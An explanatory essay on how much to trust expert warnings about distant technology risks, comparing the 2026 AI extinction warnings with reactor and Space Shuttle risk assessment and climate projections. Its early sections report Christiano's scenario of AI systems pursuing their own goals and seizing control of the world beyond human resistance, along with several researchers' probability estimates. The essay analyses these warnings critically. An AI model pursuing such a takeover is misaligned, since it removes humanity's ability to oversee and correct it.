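# How far to trust expert warnings about long-term technology risks

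## Expert warnings and the two kinds of field

Experts sometimes warn that a technology may cause serious harm unless someone acts. Outsiders can often look into the reasons themselves, or wait to see whether the harm occurs. Sometimes they can do neither, because assessing the reasons takes specialist knowledge and the harm, if it comes at all, may be decades away. The public then has to decide how far to trust the experts. A very large audience faced that decision in September 2026, when researchers at leading AI companies said publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone.

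### The warnings of September and November 2026

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In a post on X quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed him the same night and put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". A third colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern increases with seniority among employees, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

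Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal view, not a company estimate. He called the risk from existing models low and was worried about later ones. Researchers had traded numbers like his for years under the nickname p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Coxon's post brought the subject to a wider audience, drawing more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an esoteric debate turning into a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people.

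The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, about Hubinger's figure. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports his answer in full. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These remarks are slightly in tension, since someone who has no method for estimating a risk has no obvious way to rule out 1%.

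Paul Christiano also spoke up on 9 September. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, and he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He describes both numbers in a footnote as subjective beliefs and says he has no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

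Two months later, on 9 November, Christiano gave the first of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) published the text in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano opened with the sentence he called his most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would have as little effect as one person resisting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the odds at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he did not expect them to go that fast, so he hoped for much better odds. He gave no overall figure to replace September's 15%. He said there was no quantitative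 model to consult and no class of comparable events.

The coin flip, the 15% and the 10% measure different things. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of every human within ten years. Christiano's two estimates are for loss of control within shorter periods, and the coin flip applies only to a course of development that he did not expect.

### What an outsider can do with a warning

Some of the evidence behind these statements is private. In his second lecture, Christiano put the chance of a sustained speed-up in AI progress at about two in three, up from one in two, but called the data behind this estimate weak. He complained that the companies hold the key information. He said three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, had spent weeks inside Anthropic reviewing private data and had reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio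 de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). The editors of Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but in the same newsletter they thought it reckless not to take seriously people who see models before the public does.

An outsider who cannot follow the reasoning behind a forecast can usually still check whether it came true. Harford, a columnist writing in the *Financial Times* that September, recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts accountable by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. He remarked that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. If the forecast is right, nobody will be left to check it, and the chance to prevent the harm will have passed well before then. A decade without catastrophe would settle little either, because someone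 who puts the risk at 10% expects survival nine times out of ten. And if governments respond to the warning and nothing happens, observers will disagree over whether it was a false alarm or the response prevented the harm.

That leaves deference, which means adopting an expert's judgement, wholly or in part, because the expert holds it, without checking the reasons. People defer all the time. For example, a patient who takes an antibiotic on a doctor's word usually hasn't checked the reasons for prescribing it.

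Full deference would mean adopting Hubinger's figure, but other experts give different figures, and nobody can defer fully to them all. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Partial deference means shifting one's own probability towards the expert's. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the size of the shift depends on how much more likely the experts are to issue a warning if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a technology has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99. Experts then issue a warning, and the reader judges that they were four times as likely to do so if catastrophe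 lay ahead as if it did not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 99, or a little under 4%. If the experts had been equally likely to warn in either case, the reader would stay at 1%, however eminent the experts. A warning from someone who does not usually give one is therefore stronger evidence than the same warning from someone who always does. This is one reason to give some extra weight to Christiano, whom Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

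People can also act on a warning without believing its number. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and then set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the institute's advisory panel. He was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he did not know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes were so high he wanted as many people as possible to think about the risk. He estimated that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. This result is the same whether the probability of extinction is 2% or 20%, but it depends on the 0.1% figure, which, like the number in a warning,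 nobody can check.

Hinton now describes his own figure in a similar way. In a *Guardian* interview, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* summarised in October, he said that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. Nobody would get into a car, he said, after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. On this reading, he uses the number to convey seriousness, and a listener who treats it as a measurement has misunderstood it. But the car comparison gives the number some of the authority of a measurement, because people know how often cars overturn.

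### When experience makes judgement reliable

How much to shift, then, depends on whether the experts are in a position to know. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing camps, tried to say when experience puts people in that position. Klein admired experts. He had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads, and acted on it if it seemed likely to work. Kahneman had begun by assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he kept feeling sure even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. The two expected to disagree about most things but found that they mostly agreed.

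They arrived at two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, so that signs available now have a stable relationship with what happens next, which they call "high-validity". Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback on whether their judgements were right.

Firefighting and medicine largely meet both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander sees many fires. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. At the other extreme, Kahneman and Klein treat the future price of a single stock and the long-range course of politics as environments of zero validity. If public information could predict a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. On politics,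 they rely on Tetlock's study of long-term forecasts, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task itself is impossible. That is a strong inference, because the experts could also have failed by going about a hard but possible task badly.

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular, since good players win more over time though they lose many hands. But regularity doesn't help people who have had no practice with the kind of case they face. The paper's example is a crew sent into a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding in some unexpected way. Steel follows the same physics there as anywhere else, but the firefighters have never seen it fail like that.

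Extinction caused by AI is like the skyscraper in that nobody has practised predicting it, so the second condition is not met. We don't know whether the first is. The behaviour of very advanced AI might follow from its training in some regular way that people could learn, or it might depend on as many accidents as a century of politics does.

Feedback can also mislead, as it does in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a "wicked" environment. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease himself. Forecasters of distant events face a milder version of this risk, because they learn what audiences like to hear long before anyone can tell whether they were right.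 Harford observes that forecasts can win attention and build reputations without coming true, though coming true helps.

Two further findings bear on the September warnings. One is that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together and much less on how good that information is. Critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, and Coxon and Hubinger both insisted that insiders "earnestly believe" what they say. If they do, that answers the charge of hype, but their warnings could still be inaccurate, as Kahneman's sincere assessments of officer candidates were.

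The other finding is that experts are good at some of their tasks and bad at others, often without noticing which are which. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst feels equally confident in both judgements, although feedback is regular for the first and late, sparse and ambiguous for the second. The British magazine Prospect, in its coverage of the warnings, complained of a prevailing assumption that people who make a technology must know best. Training a large model is a different task from foreseeing what its distant successors will do to humanity, and success at training provides no feedback on those forecasts.

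### From intuition to models

All this concerns intuition, meaning judgements that experts make without knowing quite what prompted them. Some of the AI estimates are intuitive by their makers' own account. Hinton told CNN in August 2026, as Scribner reports, that anyone who gives such probabilities is offering a "gut feeling". But engineers calculate the load limit of a bridge, climate scientists run simulations, and Christiano reaches his conclusions through a long argument about how developers train AI models and what that training rewards. A judgement made with a model does not depend on the expert's hunches in the same way, so the two conditions need extending to cover it.

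The same paper discusses statistical formulas that replace human judges, for instance in deciding who gets a loan. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, the formulas beat human experts in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. Their advantage is greatest where the evidence only weakly predicts the outcome, because they weigh the same evidence the same way every time. But building one requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, good reason to think the variables are the right ones, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

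Applied to risk estimates instead of loan decisions, these requirements mean roughly that somebody must have tested the model by comparing its predictions with what then happened, that the outcomes must be observable and numerous enough, and that the new case must lie within the range tested. The last requirement is the easiest to overlook. A steel spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, so a few measurements allow very accurate predictions for other weights in the same range. Under enough weight, though, the steel gives way and the spring never recovers its shape. No number of measurements in the earlier range would let us predict the weight at which this happens.

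An engineering-grade claim rests on models tested against many observed outcomes, in conditions like those the claim describes. A projection-based claim extends a model, trend or argument to conditions where nobody has tested it. Many claims fall between these two extremes.

| Claim | What people have tested | When the outcome shows | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge's load limit | Materials and design formulas, on many structures | Whenever heavy traffic crosses | Engineering-grade |
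| Tomorrow's weather | Forecasting models, every day | Within a day | Engineering-grade |
| A reactor's accident rate | Failure rates of the parts; severe accidents are too rare for a close check | Soon for parts, perhaps never for the whole | Between, nearer engineering |
| Warming by 2100 | Physics and climate models, against the climate so far | Partly each decade, fully in 2100 | Between, nearer projection |
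| A war within 20 years | Long-range political forecasts, with poor results | After up to 20 years | Projection-based |
| AI extinction | Present models; nothing like the event itself | Too late to be of use | Projection-based, at the far end |

The two rows in the middle mix both kinds of claim. Engineers have seen pumps and valves fail many times. In probabilistic risk assessment, they use the failure rates of such parts to calculate the probability of an accident, but they partly assume how the failures combine into a disaster. Projections of warming rest on well-tested physics, but they apply it to a climate warmer than any that instruments have recorded, and they also depend on how much carbon dioxide people choose to emit.

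The last two rows have the same label, but they differ in whether forecasters have a base rate, which is how often something is true in a class of similar cases. For war, historians can count how many pairs of hostile states went to war within twenty years, and a forecaster with no other skill can start from that count. For AI extinction, there are no similar cases to count, as Christiano said in Toronto. Forecasters may be able to use how often experts' past warnings about technologies have proved right as a base rate, though that measures the experts' reliability rather than the danger itself.

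At the far end of the scale, there is also no direct way to test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%. Checking this takes many forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of a string of unrelated events, and none of them occurs. If the 10% is accurate, the chance of such a run drops below one in twenty only after 29 events, and extinction offers one trial at most. Wiblin introduced Christiano as one of the most calibrated people he had ever met. He may well be right, but anyone who has measured Christiano's calibration must have done so on other questions, and fractionated expertise gives reason to doubt that the skill carries over to extinction.

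A claim at the far end of the scale can still be true, and a good argument is good whatever the record of the person making it. A claim's place on the scale affects how much the expert's standing, apart from the argument, counts as a reason to believe it. Drivers are right to trust a bridge almost entirely on its engineers' standing, without asking for the calculations. Standing counts for less with a projection, so the public has to rely more on the expert's reasons, which is hard because it cannot easily examine them.

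The label applies to claims rather than professions, so one discipline can make both kinds. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Similarly, a structural engineer has better grounds for confidence when certifying an ordinary road bridge than when judging a span that is longer than any yet built and made from a new material. Engineering is more trustworthy than futurology mainly because of the mix of claims each field makes. Kahneman and Klein add that engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence, having learned its limits from quick and sometimes painful feedback.

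AI research also produces both kinds of claim, sometimes in the same talk. In his second Toronto lecture, Christiano cited a test made up of real freelance jobs of about ten hours each. According to Infobae, AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now completed around 40%. Anyone with the tasks and the models can repeat that measurement to check whether he is right. The claim that systems on this path may take control of the world within three years extrapolates from such measurements to conditions well beyond those in which anyone has made them.

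## How engineers estimate rare accidents and how well they do

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major accident was at a nuclear power plant. No commercial reactor of the water-cooled type that American utilities ran had ever melted down, so he could not work out the odds by counting past meltdowns. Earlier estimates disagreed, and the commission's staff thought them useless. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one contractor in the 1960s could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation, while another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion.

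Rasmussen got around the problem by using probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from the failure rates of parts. The histories of reactors and spacecraft are now long enough to show roughly how well it works.

### From pumps to meltdowns

A reactor core melts only after several things have gone wrong. Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a loss of power from the grid or an earthquake. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. After a burst pipe, for instance, the emergency cooling may or may not start. If it doesn't, the core melts, and the containment building then either holds or leaks.

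Analysts draw a fault tree for every system on the event tree. It works backwards from the system's failure to its possible causes, such as a failed pump, a stuck valve, or an operator who turned the wrong switch. The branches end in faults common enough for someone to have counted them. The analysts put in the rates of those faults, multiply along each path that leads to the accident, and add the results. Rasmussen's team did this for thousands of paths in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

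Most of the problems with these estimates come from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years and has two emergency pumps, either of which could save the core. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), and the core melts by this route once in 100 million years.

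Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of relays or a flood in the room where they stand. Shared causes then disable both pumps 50 times in a million demands (0.05 × 1/1,000), and independent double failures add about one more. The joint failure rate is about fifty times higher than before, and the core melts once in 2 million years, although each pump is as reliable as it was. Adding a third pump would cut the failure rate calculated without shared causes by a factor of a thousand, but would hardly reduce the rate that includes them if the shared cause disables all three.

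Wellock describes a dispute about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric claimed the odds were below 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The easiest way to get a figure as low as General Electric's is to multiply many small probabilities as if the failures were independent. One American consultant had allowed for the possibility that a single cause could disable several parts at once, and a defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

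The method does well for individual parts. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, report that the failure rates in American reactor models generally agree with operating records. That is unsurprising, since the rates come from operating experience. Whole safety systems provide a better test. The regulator compared five types of system, and four failed as often as the models imply, while the fifth had too little data. Where early analysts had relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would begin, their estimates were too high.

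Nobody can check in this way whether the list of accidents is complete. Rasmussen's team admitted that it couldn't prove its list was complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed anything that would significantly change the total.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had little regard for such calculations at the start of the Shuttle era. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing everyone on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right,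 NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The managers had no calculation to support this. NASA argued in its documents that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The safety officer at the launch range had looked at the record and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, and that great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The engineers also disagreed with one another about the chance of a main engine failure, which those at the manufacturer put at 1 in 10,000 and those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300.

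NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and then, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been right.

Engineers are better placed to estimate risk than people who warn about AI, although people sometimes cite *Challenger* to argue otherwise. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, points out that the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. The difference is still large, because although nobody had launched hundreds of Shuttles, 2,900 rocket flights were enough to rule out the managers' figure.

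Even the engineers were too optimistic. After 30 years of flights, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to the early missions and estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the shuttle on the first flight. A collectSPACE press report of NASA's recalculation gives slightly worse odds, 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was the flight that destroyed *Challenger*. These model estimates may be a little high, because at 1 in 10 per flight NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did.

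Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to estimate what a proper risk assessment would have found in 1986. They removed from the hindsight model whatever NASA had learned from the two accidents, which left about a fifth of the total risk just before *Challenger*. A careful assessment would therefore have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. That is five times too low, a serious error, but the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

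The most important feedback about the Space Shuttle's safety came from accidents. The risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources. It fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed *Challenger*. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank and more debris began to strike the vehicle.

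By 2009 NASA had a much fuller model. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight and noted that this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the model already included the lessons of both losses, so the agreement is not a successful prediction. Two losses are also so few that they are compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 18 and 1 in 530.

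### Reactors

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered an outside review in 1977 and partly rejected the study in 1979. The commission also acknowledged that the report's summary had presented such numbers with more confidence than the limited data justified.

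That March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt so early was about 2%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* leniently found the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that kind. But the accident restored the study's reputation, because small leaks and human errors of the sort that led to it were what Rasmussen's team had found, against the accepted view, could matter more than the huge pipe break designers had prepared for.

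Benjamin and colleagues compared the 1975 estimate with the world's record up to 2014. They counted three core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, an early rate of ten times the prediction. The researchers conclude that the estimate was four to ten times too low. They attribute most of the gap to causes the study left out, such as poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and operator errors at Chernobyl.

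Other analysts count differently. The entries below come partly from estimates that Siu and colleagues collected and partly from *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). They refer to core damage, a slightly wider category than a melt.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American water-cooled plants only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 | Siu and colleagues |
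| World, Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| World, Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| World, with several older reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Cochran, in Siu and colleagues |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 600 | Cochran, in Siu and colleagues |

A single tsunami wrecked the three reactors at Fukushima, so treating them as three independent events exaggerates the evidence. Chernobyl was a Soviet design outside the scope of Rasmussen's study. The strictest comparison uses only American plants, and on that comparison the study's estimate remains plausible. At a rate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. Three accidents worldwide are harder to reconcile with the estimate, because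 the chance of three or more was about 4%.

Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the American regulator, object to all such counting because it treats all plants as alike and unchanged, whereas owners have made many improvements, often because of these accidents. This is a good reason not to apply the historical rate to a plant today, but it does little to defend the 1975 estimate, which was about plants as they were then.

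Recent assessments of American plants put the chance of core damage between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The middle value is 1 in 20,000, the same as Rasmussen's team estimated. No American plant has had core damage since 1979, but there would have been about an even chance of that record if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, so we can't tell from the record which figure is closer to the truth.

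### Near misses as evidence

Because accidents are so rare, engineers study precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident but didn't. The American nuclear regulator estimates the probability that each precursor at a reactor would have led to core damage. Ten precursors with a 1-in-1,000 chance each count as a hundredth of an accident, and if they occurred over 100 reactor-years, the estimated rate is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Hundreds of precursors are on record, so the estimate can show trends that accidents are too rare to reveal.

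Wheatley and colleagues used this method to estimate that the American rate of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to an average of around 1 in 17,000 since 1980. That fits recent risk assessments, but the agreement is partly circular because the probability attached to each precursor comes from the same kind of model. Precursors are a more independent check on whether the models are complete, and about 30% of the significant precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the regulator's models.

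An accident estimate depends heavily on which events the analyst counts. After the *Challenger* disaster, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell studied the heat-resistant tiles that protected the Shuttle on its return to Earth. Maintenance crews had found a few tiles that were barely stuck on, and one technician admitted to spitting in the glue to make it set faster. Paté-Cornell recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that she and a student combined such findings with maps of debris damage from 33 flights, and in 1990 estimated that the tiles would destroy a Shuttle about once in 1,000 flights.

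NASA thought this too high. A contractor redid the analysis using tiles lost in flight instead of badly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000. Weak bonds were the better precursor because they were common enough to count before any tile fell off. Anyone who treats smaller AI harms as precursors of a catastrophe has to make a similar choice about which harms to count.

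*Columbia* broke up in 2003 after debris had damaged its heat shield during launch. Paté-Cornell had warned about loose foam and traced the paths that debris might take, but her analysis mostly left out the wing's carbon edge, where the first impact apparently occurred.

She also describes near misses that led to improvements. Her group used anonymous reports from anaesthetists in Australia to estimate, for example, that a breathing tube came loose about 7 times in 10,000 operations. This estimate assumes that the anaesthetists reported one such incident in ten. Her students found that faulty maintenance occasionally made the wing flaps of a popular airliner drop on one side. This had never caused a crash, but the students calculated how likely it was to happen during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its procedure.

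People can draw the opposite lesson from a near miss. Before *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, on several flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. He wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Some engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, had seen the erosion as Feynman later did and had argued against launching.

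### When the calculation may be wrong

All these estimates assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the stated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the expert's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. It would be almost the same if the report's figure were one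 in a trillion.

Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. High stakes don't guarantee accuracy. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model omitted the contribution of one form of lithium.

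The correction makes little difference to ordinary risks, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. It is large only when the stated probability is extremely low or extremely high. Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong therefore also lowers an estimate that disaster is nearly certain.

Some people feared that particle colliders might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

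When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with other astronomical evidence and obtained an upper bound on the risk of one in a trillion per year.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% to stay below that limit. They saw no basis for assuming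 it was that low, and concluded that the safety report did not settle the question.

The physicists partly answered this by making several separate arguments. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, and that one that did not would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If both claims were wrong, they said, black holes would have consumed dense stars long ago. Ord and colleagues accept that using separate arguments reduces the chance that all of them fail. The physicists' paper gave no probability, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of its authors, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the number itself.

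The weak point of the flawed-argument formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. A technology isn't dangerous just because a proof of its safety contains a mistake, and when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the Brookhaven argument, the stated risk became smaller. Someone who has other grounds for thinking it wildly implausible that a black hole could swallow the planet can choose a value far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to use. They have a better reply to the objection that, by their reasoning, even dropping a pencil would be too risky. They say that with no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. They also calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the estimate rises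 to about one in 10 million.

### Which engineering claims earn strong deference

Outsiders have good reason to accept, almost without question, an engineer's estimate of how often a pump or a backup generator fails. Engineers' comparisons of two versions of the same plant are also fairly reliable, because a mistake that affects both calculations mostly cancels out. Regulators often use risk assessments this way, for instance to decide whether a proposed change would make a plant noticeably more dangerous.

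Estimates of the probability of losing a complete machine deserve less trust, especially when the machine is new. Benjamin and colleagues compared several rockets' early losses with the losses expected from risks their designers knew about. For the Soviet family that includes Soyuz, which was developed very hurriedly, total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For Delta, which engineers built from an earlier rocket after replacing its unreliable parts, there was almost no difference. A sensible reader would therefore multiply the estimated risk of a novel machine by roughly three to ten, and trust the estimate more if the machine is based on a long-serving design.

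High estimates are easier to support than low ones. Two losses in 135 flights show that a risk is nowhere near 1 in 100,000. Showing that it is that low would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. So an engineer who warns that a machine is dangerous can often point to past failures, while one who says it is extremely safe has to rely on a model.

For the newest reactor designs, assessments give core-damage rates between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25 million per reactor-year. These are projection-based claims. They use measured failure rates and the same fault and event trees as other assessments, but they also depend on the analysts having thought of every important way the plant could fail. At the lowest of these rates, 400 reactors would average one core-damage accident about every 60,000 years. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, they would still average only one about every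 600 years.

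## How well long-range projections have held up

Few people will live long enough to learn whether the newest reactors are as safe as their designers calculate, but many older projections are easier to check because the years they described have passed. In the 1970s, climate scientists were already projecting temperatures for the early 2000s, and in 1988 Tetlock asked experts which countries would have declared nuclear weapons 25 years later.

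Old forecasts are often hard to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. For example, a 1975 forecast was that by 2000 a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates", but it is unclear whether a brief burst would count. The projections that can be checked therefore over-represent quantities that people still measure in the same way, such as temperatures and deaths.

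### Climate

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures observed up to 2017 or the year the projection ended. Ten matched the observed warming to within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. In the early 1970s people thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have wrongly projected further cooling.

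A climate projection combines an assumption about how much extra heat greenhouse gases and other influences will trap with a physical model of how much the planet warms in response. Climate scientists call this extra heat forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming per decade, based on an assumed rise in forcing of 0.6 watts per square metre per decade. Forcing in fact rises by 0.4 watts and the world warms by 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50% too high because the assumed rise in forcing was 50% too high. The physical model was right, since warming was half a degree per watt in both the projection and reality.

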